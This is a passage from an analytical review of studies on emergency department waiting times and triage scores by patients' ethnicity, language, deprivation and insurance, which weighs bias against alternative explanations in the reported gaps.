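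Across 22,291 admissions, Black patients boarded 14 minutes longer than White patients and patients whose main language was not English boarded 15 minutes longer than English speakers. Neither gap was statistically significant. (The paper's abstract drops the minus signs from the lower ends of the two ranges, which makes both look like clear delays.)

The study can't establish that the algorithm was responsible for this result. The data are compatible with Black patients boarding anywhere from 22 minutes less to 51 minutes more than White patients, a range that easily includes the seven minutes that Olson and colleagues found elsewhere in the city. The average patient boarded for 21 hours, so a gap of a few minutes would be hard to detect among much larger variations. Prucnal and colleagues also had no comparison with the period before the algorithm or with a similar hospital without one.

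### Sweden, New Zealand and Israel

The largest study, *Individual Patient Sociodemographic Characteristics Are Associated With Waiting Time to Physician Assessment* (Malmer, Fällman and colleagues, 2025), analysed 1,744,301 adult visits to the Stockholm region's seven EDs between 2012 and 2016. It excluded the most urgent patients, who see a doctor at once. Swedish records contain country of birth but not ethnicity, so people born in Stockholm to immigrant parents count as Swedish.

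Patients born outside the EU and the Nordic countries had a median wait of 65 minutes, compared with 57 minutes for those born in Sweden. After adjustment for age, sex, education, triage priority, complaint, admission, crowding, time and hospital, they waited 6% longer, or about five minutes. Patients from other Nordic countries waited 2% longer and those from the rest of the EU 3% longer. Women over 80 who were born outside the EU and had less than ten years of schooling waited an estimated 16% longer than young, well-educated, Swedish-born men. The paper gives this difference as 14 minutes in one place and 10 in another, but 16% of its 81-minute baseline is 13 minutes.

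The differences between hospitals were far larger. The median wait was 28 minutes at the fastest hospital and 97 at the slowest, and after adjustment patients at the slowest waited more than three times as long. These differences contributed little to the gap by country of birth, because the slowest hospital took 22% of visits by Swedish-born patients but only 15% of visits by those born outside the EU and Nordic countries. If every patient had waited the average time for their hospital, the two groups' averages would have differed by no more than about a minute. The Stockholm gap arises within hospitals, unlike most of the gap for Black children in the United States.

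*Emergency Department Length of Stay for Maori and European Patients* (Prisk, Godfrey and Lawrence, 2016) reviewed 80,714 records from one provincial hospital in New Zealand. Māori patients stayed an average of 267 minutes, compared with 316 for European patients. As in the Nuffield Trust's English figures, age explains much of the difference, since the average Māori patient was 30 and the average European patient was 47. Among children under two and adults over 80, Māori patients stayed longer than European patients.

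The researchers then built a model of length of stay, from which ethnicity was dropped as uninformative. This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds, because the model also included blood tests, X-rays and use of the observation area, all of which lengthen a stay and were less common for Māori patients. If staff investigated Māori patients too little, the model would attribute their shorter stays to fewer investigations rather than to ethnicity. More Māori patients also left on their own initiative, which shortens a stay for a bad reason. The hospital's records of when patients first saw a doctor were too unreliable to use, so Prisk and colleagues could not test for a gap in waiting time.

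Feldman, Allon and colleagues (2017), in *Emergency Department waiting times in a tertiary children's hospital in Israel*, found similar waiting times for the 55,497 Jewish and 27,386 Arab children who came to a children's hospital in Haifa between 2011 and 2015. This is a clearer null result, because the sample was probably large enough to detect a gap as large as the one in Stockholm.

### Language and interpreters

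In *Increased Time to Provider for Patients With a Non-English Language Preference*, Rimawi, Sung and colleagues (2025) studied 262,203 adult visits to one Michigan hospital between 2019 and 2023. They measured the time from a patient's move to a treatment area until a doctor or physician assistant signed up to see them, which leaves out the time in the waiting room. Patients who preferred a language other than English waited longer. Waiting for an interpreter cannot directly explain this delay, because clinicians there usually call an interpreter only after they have taken on the patient.

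They also read the triage notes of all 8,227 visits by patients who preferred another language, to see whether the nurse had mentioned it.

| Median time until a clinician signed up | English speakers | Other language, not in the note | Other language, mentioned in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 11 min | 13 min | 15 min |
| More than 30 people in the waiting room | 12 min | 17 min | 21 min |
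| Arrival between 7 pm and 7 am | 19 min | 25 min | 28 min |

After adjustment for triage level, time of day and crowding, speakers of other languages waited 26% longer than English speakers if their note mentioned their language, and 9% longer if it did not. Clinicians in this department can choose whom to see next. Some of them probably see the note, expect a slow consultation and pick someone else, especially when the department is busy. But nurses may also mention language more often when a patient is hard to assess for other reasons. Patients whose notes mentioned language were on average six years older than English speakers, and Rimawi and colleagues did not adjust for age or complaint.

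Stockholm's doctors also choose their own patients, and they can see each patient's name before choosing. Interpreters there are booked after a doctor has chosen the patient, so booking them did not lengthen the recorded wait either. In both places, part of the delay arises after the nurse has set the urgency level, so a predictor that set every level perfectly would not remove that part.

Interpreters matter more once the consultation starts. *Evaluation of Disparities in Emergency Department Admission and Wait Times* (Wong-Castillo, Berger and colleagues, 2025) examined 58,079 visits to San Francisco's public trauma hospital in 2020, about a quarter of them by patients who preferred a language other than English. After adjustment for age and triage level, these patients waited 5.4 minutes longer for a room and 15.6 minutes longer for a decision, both measured from arrival. About ten minutes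 of the longer wait for a decision therefore arose after the patient had a room.

The delays were longest for minor problems. At ESI level 4, Spanish speakers waited 31 minutes longer for a decision than English speakers, and Chinese speakers 48 minutes longer. Wong-Castillo and colleagues point out that life-threatening illness sets off a standard sequence of treatment, while a minor complaint may need a long conversation. Doctors who can't get a clear account of the symptoms may also order more tests.

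At Beth Israel, the recorded wait ends when a doctor claims the patient on the computer. If the doctor then has to find an interpreter, that time counts toward the next interval, so the patient waits longer to talk with the doctor than the recorded figure suggests. None of these studies measured how long patients waited for an interpreter. Carreras Tartak and colleagues cite an earlier study that came closer by comparing length of stay. It found no clear difference between English speakers and patients with limited English, but within the limited-English group, those who needed an interpreter stayed longer than those who did not.

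Interpreter shortages are at least partly a choice by hospitals. American hospitals must provide language support around the clock to keep their accreditation, but Michael Paasche-Orlow, who worked on the 2013 to 2017 survey analysis, told White that many often fail to do so.

### Whether a few minutes matter

Waiting three minutes longer probably does not harm most patients. The English figures that link long stays to deaths compare stays that differ by hours, so they provide little evidence about the effect of waiting 27 minutes rather than 24.

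A short delay is most likely to matter in heart attacks and strokes, because heart muscle or brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Awad and colleagues argue that a three-minute delay in seeing a clinician can hold up blood tests, the reading of the heart tracing and treatment. But their hospital aims to record a heart tracing within ten minutes of arrival, and nurses can do this and take blood before any clinician sees the patient. The study did not measure whether Hispanic patients had delayed tests or worse outcomes.

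Even a much longer delay may not lead to measurably worse outcomes. *Non-English primary language and disparities in stroke outcomes after mechanical thrombectomy* looked at patients at one hospital who had a procedure to remove a clot from the brain. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 29 minutes longer for those whose main language was not English. But the two groups were about equally likely to leave hospital with little or no disability, possibly because the total time from the start of the stroke to the reopening of the artery did not differ clearly between them.

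At Beth Israel, the gap between Black and White patients was wider among those who waited longest. A quarter of White patients waited more than 62 minutes for a physician, while a quarter of Black patients waited more than 73. That is a gap of 11 minutes before any adjustment, compared with 7 at the median. Delays also add up over a visit. A Hispanic patient there who waited three minutes longer for a physician and 21 minutes longer for a decision would have waited 24 minutes longer in total before boarding began.

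Carreras Tartak and colleagues argue that small delays across nearly 100,000 visits add up to many hours. Three minutes for each of the 21,356 visits by Black patients would come to more than 1,000 hours. But that total measures harm only if every extra minute is about equally harmful, no matter who waits. If harm begins only after a certain delay, it depends on how many patients the extra minutes push past that point, and none of these studies counted them.

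## Waiting times by income, insurance and neighbourhood deprivation

English hospitals do not record patients' incomes, so researchers usually use postcodes to place each patient in a small area, which the Index of Multiple Deprivation (IMD) ranks from most to least deprived. The index combines income with other disadvantages, including local ill health, so using it to study health care is slightly circular. Francetic, Meacock and colleagues (2024) used only its income component in *Disorderly Queues*.

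American hospitals record patients' insurance for billing. Being uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, is a rough marker of poverty. Researchers there can also use the Area Deprivation Index, which combines 17 measures of a neighbourhood, such as family income and schooling, according to *Area-based Deprivation Indices and Healthcare-Associated Infections*. In Stockholm, Malmer and colleagues had each patient's own level of education from public registers.

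Area measures of deprivation tend to understate the gap in waiting times between poor and better-off people. Suppose 40% of residents are poor in a deprived area and 10% in an affluent one, and poor patients wait ten minutes longer than others wherever they live. The average wait for patients from the deprived area is only three minutes longer (0.30 × 10), because most of them are not poor and some patients from the affluent area are.

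A postcode also determines which hospital and GP are nearest, so a gap in waits between areas may have little to do with residents' incomes. Nor is it useful for studying people without a settled address. *Homelessness and Emergency Department Use* (Weerasinghe and Campbell, 2023) compared waits by housing status at the largest specialist hospital in Atlantic Canada. *Waiting times in Emergency Departments* (Nicodemo and Pope, 2024) cites American evidence that homeless patients wait longer.

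### Attendance and waiting

People in poorer areas use EDs more. The Office for National Statistics linked census answers to hospital records for 51.8 million people in England, of whom 22% went to A&E at least once between March 2021 and March 2022. After adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity, the odds of going were 1.69 times as high in the most deprived tenth of areas as in the least deprived tenth. If 18 in 100 people from the least deprived areas went, about 27 in 100 from the most deprived areas would have gone. Adjusting for past illness and disability lowered the odds ratio to 1.41. Comparisons by occupation and by qualifications gave broadly similar results, so postcode seems to be an adequate measure of socioeconomic position for studying attendance.

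Australia has a similar pattern. *Emergency department presentations*, from the national health statistics agency (AIHW), gives 398 visits per 1,000 people in the second most disadvantaged group of areas and 221 in the least disadvantaged.

People in deprived areas make more ED visits, and the excess is greatest for minor problems. In England, the odds of a visit that staff recorded as low-urgency were 2.26 times as high in the most deprived tenth of areas. Visits for conditions needing immediate care showed no clear gradient with deprivation, and after adjustment for health their odds were 1.2 times as high in the least deprived tenth. Because patients with minor problems rightly wait longer, a raw comparison would show longer waits for deprived patients even in a fair ED.

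The Office for National Statistics suggests that people in deprived areas have trouble seeing a GP, or prefer A&E for minor problems. But if staff tend to underrate the urgency of deprived patients' conditions, some visits recorded as low-urgency were not minor, and adjusting for the urgency level they assigned would remove part of the disparity being measured.

### Ambulance patients across England

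The main national evidence on waits comes from *Socioeconomic inequality in access to timely and appropriate care in emergency departments* (Turner and colleagues, 2022), a study of patients who arrived by ambulance at all major English EDs in the financial year 2016/17. It found that patients from more deprived areas waited longer at some stages of their care. According to the University of Manchester's *Study suggests A&E staff give lower priority to patients from deprived areas* (2022), they waited 2.2% longer for treatment to start than patients from affluent areas with the same conditions at the same hospital. That is about 80 seconds on a one-hour wait.

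Patients from deprived areas also received less complex treatment in the ED. They were 2% less likely to be admitted and 7% less likely to be referred for follow-up care. They were almost 6% more likely to return to the ED within seven days and almost 5% more likely to die within 30 days.

Turner and colleagues suggest, mostly by ruling out other explanations, that unconscious bias in encounters between staff and patients may be part of the reason for the gap. Slower hospitals can't explain a gap between patients at the same hospital. Time pressure isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the gap was there when departments were less crowded. Severity of illness doesn't seem to explain it, since deprived patients were at least as severely ill on arrival as the others, despite being younger on average.

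The argument is reasonable but far from conclusive. Nobody observed the encounters, and patients with the same diagnosis can vary widely in severity. Patients may also differ in how clearly they describe their symptoms, or in whether a relative is there to press for attention. These differences could delay care even if the doctor is unbiased. The extra deaths are weaker evidence than they seem, because people in deprived areas have worse underlying health and would probably die at higher rates even with identical care.

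Francetic and colleagues analysed between 10.5 and 11.9 million visits to 135 English EDs in 2017/18 by walk-in and ambulance patients. Their models compare patients within the same ED and adjust for age, diagnosis, recent hospital use, referral route, mode of arrival and time of day.

| Interval | Average | Extra time, most deprived fifth compared with least |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to initial assessment | 15.9 min | 0.1 min (could be chance) |
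| Initial assessment to start of treatment | 63.7 min | 1.3 min |

The 1.3 minutes is 2.1% of the average, very close to the figure for ambulance patients a year earlier. The extra time rises steadily with deprivation, from 0.4 minutes in the second least deprived fifth to 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 minutes in the next three. A gradient this regular is unlikely to be due to chance. Deprived patients seem to reach triage as quickly as other patients and to wait longer only afterwards.

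### Referral routes in Cambridge

*Socioeconomic inequality and access to emergency care* (Madia, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what happens before the patient arrives. It covers 482,787 visits by people aged 16 and over to Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge between 2019 and 2023. The hospital's records include an early warning score based on vital signs, which measures illness better than a diagnosis alone.

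GPs had referred 4.7% of patients from the most deprived tenth of areas and 14.7% of those from the least deprived. After adjustment for age, complaint, vital signs, place of residence and other factors, the gap was 4.6 percentage points, so these factors were associated with more than half of the raw difference. Patients from the most deprived areas were also 2.8 points less likely to come through NHS 111, the health service's advice line. Police and other non-medical services sent 3.3% of patients from the most deprived areas, compared with 0.4% of those from the least deprived.

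The paper's abstract says that 32% of arrivals from the most deprived areas were by ambulance, compared with 24% from the least deprived. The 32% is hard to reconcile with the paper's results, where ambulance use peaks at about 30% in moderately deprived areas. It may be an adjusted figure, since the adjusted difference is also about eight percentage points.

After Madia and colleagues adjusted for referral route, deprivation made little difference to how long patients spent in the department. The table shows ranges across the ten levels of deprivation.

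| Route to the ED | Adjusted total time in the ED | Stayed four hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 347–351 min | 51% |
| GP referral | 329–333 min | 50% |
| Self-referral | 316–320 min | 47–48% |
| NHS 111 | 307–311 min | 47–48% |

According to a University of Oxford article on the findings, deprived patients are not systematically disadvantaged compared with others who arrive by the same route. It describes two stages of inequality, first in access to referral and then in the consequences of the route by which patients arrive.

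If people in deprived areas can't get a GP appointment, comparing only patients who arrived by the same route attributes part of the inequality in waiting times to GP access instead of the hospital. That part is still unfair, but it needs a different remedy, because training ED staff would not produce more GP appointments. The data also do not separate people who came by ambulance because they were badly hurt from those who came that way because they had no better option.

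Differences in arrival route also add little to the average stay. If, among 100 patients from the least deprived areas, ten GP referrals were replaced by eight ambulance arrivals and two self-referrals, the average stay would grow by only about one minute, based on the averages in the table. This is because GP-referred patients also stay a long time. The abstract links GP referral to shorter stays, but in the results GP-referred patients have the second-longest stays. Raw differences between routes may well be larger, but part of them would reflect how ill the patients were.

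The model may also over-adjust, because it controls for the part of the ED where each patient was first treated, and staff choose that part. And Madia and colleagues measured the whole stay, so a delay of a minute or two before treatment would barely change its length.

The findings of Madia and colleagues conflict less with those of Turner and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Madia and colleagues put the remaining differences by deprivation at 5 to 10 minutes, although the ranges they print span only about four minutes. For stays of more than five hours, that is a difference of roughly 1% to 3%, similar to the national 2.2%. One team considered a gap of this size clinically negligible and the other took it as a sign of possible bias, but both could be right. Cambridge is also an unusual place to study the effects of poverty, because only 8% of the visits came from the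 most deprived 30% of areas.

### Between hospitals

The Addenbrooke's records are one of the sources for ED-WAITS, an Oxford-led project studying whether deprived patients attend hospitals with longer waits, wait longer than other patients at the same hospital, or both. Under Nicodemo and Pope's protocol, the team would analyse national records and shadow 60 staff and 80 patients in four EDs. Three of the four would be in highly deprived areas, according to the University of Oxford project summary. The work was due to finish in July 2025.

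The team discussed the findings at a workshop in June 2026. According to the University of Oxford's account, the emergency consultant James Ray said that differences by deprivation are hard to see during a shift and are greater between hospitals than within them. His first point fits the national studies, since staff in a crowded department would not notice a gap of 80 seconds. His point about hospitals may be true, but the account gives no national figures for it.

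In the Nuffield Trust's averages, stays barely differed between rich and poor areas of England. This may not contradict Ray, because the averages do not adjust for age. Deprived patients tend to be younger, which could hide slower hospitals in poor areas.

Another speaker, the emergency doctor Alex Novak, warned that a remedy English officials considered during the pandemic, the "Copenhagen model", could widen the gap. It would have moved patients with a proper referral through the ED faster, and fewer deprived patients have one. The machine-learning researcher Siddarth Arora opposed showing doctors a deprivation score in the ED. The score describes a postcode, and Arora thought it unfair to make consultants responsible for structural inequality when they have seconds to decide.

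### Insurance and income in North America

The American evidence on insurance is thinner. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* covers only ESI level 3 patients at the Texas hospital. Uninsured patients waited at least half an hour in 52% of their visits, compared with 46% for insured patients. (The paper prints 46.7% for the insured, but its counts give 46.0%.) These figures are unadjusted. Only 17% of patients who came by ambulance waited that long, compared with 61% of those who came by private car, so part of the gap could arise if uninsured patients avoid ambulances because of the cost.

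The same wait may also harm some patients more than others. De Araujo, Khraiche and Tukan (2013), in *Does overcrowding and health insurance type impact patient outcomes in emergency departments?*, studied about 32,000 patients at one ED in the American Southwest. Long waits caused by crowding worsened outcomes for everyone, but more so for patients with Medicaid or no insurance than for those with private insurance or Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. If that holds elsewhere, the same delay harms poorer patients more, so their need is greater and they should wait less, but one hospital's data from before 2013 can't establish that it does.

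*Beyond Wait Times* reports that 11.5% of ED visits in the Canadian province of New Brunswick in 2023–24 ended with the patient leaving unseen. It also cites research by Tropea and colleagues, who found that the odds of leaving fell with each extra $10,000 of household income. In England, Turner and colleagues found that deprived patients were substantially more likely to leave without treatment.

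Patients who leave before treatment distort the recorded waits. Suppose nine patients wait an hour for treatment and a tenth would have to wait five. The average would be 1 hour 24 minutes, but if the tenth goes home, the records show an average of one hour. If deprived patients are more likely to leave during the longest waits, studies of the time to treatment understate how much longer they wait than other patients.

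### How far deprivation accounts for ethnic gaps

Deprivation can explain an ethnic gap in waiting times only if a larger share of minority patients live in deprived areas and patients from those areas wait longer. The part of the gap it explains is roughly the difference in shares multiplied by the extra wait. Suppose that half of Black patients and a quarter of White patients live in the most deprived fifth of areas, and everyone else lives in the least deprived fifth. With the extra 1.3 minutes that Francetic and colleagues found, deprivation would add about 20 seconds (0.25 × 1.3 minutes) to the average wait of Black patients relative to White patients.

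Even if every Black patient lived in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods and every White patient in the least deprived fifth, deprivation would account for a gap of only 1.3 minutes. It therefore seems to explain little of the 21 extra minutes that Black patients under 20 spend in English A&E departments. The comparison is loose because the 21 minutes are measured over the whole stay, but even the largest whole-stay difference by deprivation in Cambridge, ten minutes, is less than half of that. Nuffield Trust's *Analysis reveals ‘hugely concerning’ disparities in waiting times between different patient groups* (2024) says that the reasons for the gap are not well understood and calls for work on whether structural racism contributes.

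Francetic and colleagues also compared ethnic groups, adjusting for deprivation and other factors. Black patients waited 0.7 minutes longer than White patients between assessment and treatment, and Asian patients waited 0.6 minutes longer than White patients, but either difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with a gap of up to about 1.8 minutes for Black patients. Because the model included deprivation from the start, we cannot tell from these results how much adjusting for it reduced the original gap.

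A patient's own poverty might explain more of the racial and ethnic gaps in waiting times than neighbourhood deprivation does. In Stockholm, however, patients born outside the EU and the Nordic countries still waited 6% longer after Malmer and colleagues adjusted for each person's education. Insurance could explain some of the gap in the United States, since the Black–White difference in boarding at two Boston hospitals was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for insurance. American hospitals know how each patient will pay, whereas English ED staff would have to guess a patient's income from their address, accent or clothes.

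## Urgency scores that are too low

Many waiting-time studies compare patients at the same triage level, which is of little use if nurses assign the levels wrongly. A patient assigned ESI level 3 who should be level 2 is under-triaged, and the reverse is over-triage. Under-triage can mean a long delay. At the hospital studied in *Racial Disparities in Triage Acuity and Time to Provider in Adult Patients* (2026), a conference abstract on 854 visits for fever, level-2 patients waited an average of 60 minutes for a clinician and level-3 patients waited 130.

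To show that a score was too low, researchers need another measure of how urgent the patient's condition was. They have used the treatment the patient later received, the amount of work the physician did, and the level the ESI handbook's rules would assign. All three depend partly on what hospital staff did or wrote down, so unequal treatment can distort the measure as well as the score.

### What happened after triage

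The largest study, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 EDs in northern California between 2016 and 2020. It comes from the Kaiser Permanente researchers who also set out to build a triage predictor. Emergency doctors and nurses on the team ranked treatments by how critical they are, then wrote a rule for each ESI level. A level-3 patient counted as under-triaged if they later received a critical treatment, such as a ventilator or certain emergency drugs, and as over-triaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records by hand agreed with the rules in 96% of cases.

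By this standard, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits. They over-triaged 28.9% and under-triaged only 3.3%, but critical illness is rare, so a small share of visits can include many of the sickest patients. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to just 65.9% of the patients who later needed critical treatment. They assigned level 4 to some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs.

| Patients | Under-triaged | Over-triaged | Adjusted risk of under-triage, relative to White patients | Adjusted risk of over-triage, relative to White patients |
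|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 26.0% | – | – |
| Black | 4.0% | 34.6% | 18.5% higher | 4.6% higher |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 31.0% | 1% higher (could be chance) | 1% lower |
| Asian | 3.1% | 27.8% | 1% higher (could be chance) | 2% lower |

The raw gap between Black and White patients is about nine extra under-triaged visits per 1,000. The adjusted figures allow for age, sex, language, neighbourhood deprivation, past illness, vital signs, hospital and other factors, though the list does not include the patient's complaint. Black men's risk of under-triage was 41% higher than White women's. Language had the opposite effect from what one might expect, since patients whose main language was not English had a 5% lower risk of under-triage than English speakers. (The paper's discussion lists Hispanic patients among those with higher adjusted rates of mistriage, but its own adjusted figures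 don't show this.)

Sax and colleagues found more under-triage and more over-triage among Black patients, which suggests that the scores track Black patients' illness less closely. If nurses had only required Black patients to be sicker to get the same score, there would have been more under-triage but less over-triage. Another possible explanation is that doctors order fewer tests for Black patients than for equally ill White patients. Some correct scores would then look like over-triage, because the patient used few resources. Some under-triage would also go uncounted, because a patient who needed an emergency drug but never got it would look like one who didn't need it.

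Judging a score by later events also relies on hindsight. In 24,181 visits, a level-3 patient counted as under-triaged because they received an emergency drug. In about half of these visits, the drug was concentrated glucose for low blood sugar. Many of those patients took insulin or similar medicines. If their blood sugar fell while they were waiting, the nurse's score may have been reasonable when they arrived.

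### How much work the physician did

American hospitals measure a physician's effort in work relative value units, which they use for billing. A CT scan or intravenous painkillers raise the total for a visit. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) compared these units with ESI scores for 249,829 visits to seven EDs in the northeastern United States, all for one of five common complaints. A higher ESI score means a less urgent case.

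| Complaint | Mean ESI score: White / Black / Hispanic | Mean work units: White / Black / Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 2.55 / 2.62 / 2.68 | 3.55 / 4.32 / 4.13 |
| Abdominal pain | 2.88 / 2.92 / 2.96 | 3.98 / 4.51 / 4.26 |
| Shortness of breath | 2.70 / 2.70 / 2.79 | 3.54 / 4.13 / 3.87 |
| Nausea or vomiting | 2.90 / 2.97 / 3.02 | 3.60 / 3.91 / 3.54 |
| Fall | 2.91 / 3.11 / 3.14 | 4.53 / 4.60 / 4.44 |

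If every patient with chest pain were at level 2 or 3, a gap of 0.07 between Black and White patients would mean that seven more Black patients in every hundred started at level 3. Physicians then did 22% more work for Black patients with chest pain than for White patients. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the disparity in triage may matter more than the scores alone suggest.

However, the gap in scores does not closely match the gap in physician work. For shortness of breath, Black and White patients had the same average score, yet physicians did 17% more work for Black patients. For falls, the score gap was the largest of any complaint, but the work gap was small enough to be due to chance. White patients were also much older (a median of 56, against 41 for Black patients), which may justify more urgent scores after a fall, but the score gap remained among patients under 65.

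Under-triage therefore can't be the only reason for the extra work. Language probably contributed, since physicians did 18% more work for chest-pain patients whose main language was not English than for English speakers. Differences between hospitals could also have contributed, because the analysis compared simple averages without adjusting for vital signs or for which of the seven EDs the patient visited. More Black patients may have gone to the two large academic hospitals, where physicians may do more for every patient.

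*Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* (Joseph, Landry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, instead found more physician work for White patients. This could mean that other patients' lower urgency scores were correct, or equally that nurses and physicians both underestimated how ill those patients were. Physician work is probably the weakest of the three measures, because almost any result has both an innocent and a troubling explanation.

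### What the handbook's rules say

Applying the ESI handbook to what staff knew when the patient arrived avoids most hindsight bias. This works only if the records contain the facts the handbook's rules refer to.

Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, combined handbook criteria with later treatment to judge triage at 74,564 visits by children with mental or behavioural health problems. A child assigned level 3 counted as under-triaged if their first vital signs were in the high-risk range for their age, they rated their pain at 7 or more, or they were not fully alert. The pain criterion is stricter than the handbook's, under which nurses need only consider level 2 for severe pain.

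Nurses under-triaged nearly equal shares of Hispanic (8.1%), Black (8.3%) and White (8.5%) children. After adjustment for the hospital, age, language, mode of arrival and other factors, the odds of under-triage rather than correct triage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children. These gaps depend heavily on the statistical model. Black children also had higher odds of over-triage, as at Kaiser.

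The study's rules classed 57% of the visits as over-triaged, but some of those scores were presumably correct. The handbook recommends level 2 for any child who is a danger to themselves or others, and the database did not record that danger. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that biased use of tests and treatment could distort their measure.

Milà and colleagues (2026) used a program to apply the ESI handbook's rules to 1.4 million visits at four EDs. They then matched patients from different groups and compared the scores that nurses had given them at each site. The gaps in scores were concentrated among patients whom the program rated as lower risk. They interpret this as nurses more often giving White patients the benefit of the doubt.

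Suppose the program puts 100 White patients and 100 Black patients at level 3, and nurses move 20 of the White patients and 14 of the Black patients up to level 2 out of concern. When the program itself assigns level 2, the nurses nearly always agree, whatever the patient's race. In this example, Black patients get the urgency that the rules clearly require, but nurses less often raise their urgency as a precaution.

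Whether this is under-triage depends on how ill the patients moved to level 2 were. If all 20 White patients needed level 2, and 20 Black patients did too, nurses under-triaged six Black patients. If none of them needed it, nurses over-triaged 20 White patients and 14 Black patients. Black patients are worse off in both cases, because more White patients go ahead of them.

### Benefit of the doubt or unrecorded signs

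The main rival explanation is that nurses respond to signs that never reach the records, such as paleness, sweating or trouble walking. The program uses only a complaint and a set of numbers. If more of the White patients at the program's level 3 looked ill, nurses would be right to move more of them up. Matching can't rule this out, because researchers can only match patients on recorded facts.

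The gaps are concentrated among lower-risk patients, but this doesn't help to decide whether unrecorded signs or bias explains them. Both would matter most when the recorded facts are unremarkable. When a patient's heart rate is dangerously high, for example, neither their general appearance nor their race is likely to have much influence on the nurse's score.

Admission rates offer another way to test whether nurses, when in doubt, gave White children more urgent scores. Coggan and colleagues compared these rates at the Boston children's ED, which is apparently one of Milà and colleagues' four sites. At level 2, the odds of admission were 14% lower for Black children and 17% lower for Hispanic children than for comparable White children. At level 3, they were 33% and 25% lower. This is the opposite of what we would expect if nurses had favored White children in this way, because level 2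 would then contain more White children who turned out not to be seriously ill, and doctors would admit a smaller share of them.

This counts somewhat against the idea that White children got level 2 too easily. But doctors decide on admission, and they may also give White children the benefit of the doubt. Coggan and colleagues found that racial gaps in admission shrank as heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level became more abnormal. Admission decisions therefore show the same pattern as the triage scores and aren't a neutral check on them.

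#### Symptoms and measurements

If judgement causes the gap, the gap should be wider for symptoms that patients describe than for problems that staff can measure. Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*, using 297,355 adult visits to an academic ED between 2016 and 2019. Nurses there sent patients to areas for high, medium or low urgency. The table gives each group's odds of starting in the high-urgency area relative to White patients, adjusted for age, sex, mode of arrival and hospital admission.

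| Complaint | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Chest pain | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Any pain | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Fever | 1.08 (could be chance) | 1.00 (could be chance) |
| Low blood pressure | 0.99 (could be chance) | 0.99 (could be chance) |
| Altered mental state | 1.06 (could be chance) | 1.07 (could be chance) |

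All patients with a suspected stroke or a major type of heart attack went to the high-urgency area because a protocol required it, so their placement could not differ between groups.

The pattern fits the prediction, but some of the reassuring results come from few patients. Only 638 visits were for altered mental state, so Black patients' true odds could be anywhere from 56% lower to 154% higher than White patients'. The fever result is more precise, and it suggests that Black patients are unlikely to face a gap as wide as the one for pain.

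The 2026 conference abstract on fever nevertheless reports such a gap at another hospital. Black patients' odds of getting level 2 rather than level 3 were 40% lower than White patients', after adjustment for temperature, oxygen level, blood pressure, insurance and other factors. The study is small, and the true difference could be as little as 10%. Still, temperature alone doesn't determine the score, since the nurse has to decide whether a feverish patient looks seriously ill.

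Peitzman and colleagues also looked at all patients who ended their visit in the high-urgency area. Black patients' odds of having started in a less urgent area were 47% higher than White patients', and Hispanic patients' odds were 27% higher. The researchers argue that staff had underestimated these patients' needs, so milder illness can't fully explain their lower scores.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because accurate triage could produce the same disparity. Suppose nurses make no mistakes, and 2% of patients of either race who start in less urgent areas later get worse and move to the high-urgency area. In the raw data, about 19% of White patients and 12% of Black patients started in the high-urgency area. Out of 1,000 White patients, 190 would start there and 16 would move there later, so 8% of the final group would have moved. Out of 1,000 Black patients, 120 would start there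 and 18 would move there later, so the share would be 13%. Black patients would seem to be under-triaged more often, even though triage was accurate for both groups. Adjusting for age, mode of arrival and admission should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

#### Identical cases with different actors

The best way to exclude unrecorded signs is to show nurses the same case with patients of different races. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an experiment with four filmed triage cases whose correct answers were known from the ESI handbook. White, Black and Hispanic actors each played every case. The researchers randomly assigned nurses from five EDs to one version of each case.

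The 191 participating nurses scored 721 cases. They under-triaged 18% of the White actors, 22% of the Black actors and 24% of the Hispanic actors, differences that could easily be due to chance. In a model that adjusted for the actor's sex and for differences between cases, nurses and hospitals, the odds of under-triage were 68% higher for Hispanic actors than for White actors, which was barely statistically significant, and 53% higher for Black actors, which was not significant. Nurses sent all three groups to similar parts of the department.

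These results make it more likely that bias explains some of the gap in real scores, because the actors had no hidden illness for nurses to notice. But only 24% of the invited nurses responded, and some of them may have guessed the purpose. With so few films, the results could also reflect how convincingly a particular actor played someone in pain. The data are consistent with a large bias against Black patients or a very small one in the other direction.

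### Replacing nurses' scores with the program's

Milà and colleagues also projected what would happen if the program's scores replaced nurses' scores. A rule-based program applies the same rules to every patient, so it removes any gap that comes from nurses' discretion. How much this helps depends on whether that discretion was useful.

In the invented department, the program would return to level 3 all 34 patients whom nurses had moved up to level 2. The gap in scores would close, but no Black patient would get a more urgent score. Black patients at level 3 would still gain a little, since fewer people would go ahead of them. But if the nurses had been right about half of the 34, under-triage would rise in both groups, because ten White patients and seven Black patients who needed level 2 would now wait too long.

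Any projection of this kind also assumes that the recorded facts are accurate. If a nurse takes a Black patient's pain less seriously and writes down a lower number, the program will correctly apply its rules to a number that is too low. Most hospitals would probably also want to let nurses overrule the program, which would bring back some of the discretion.

### Fast-track areas

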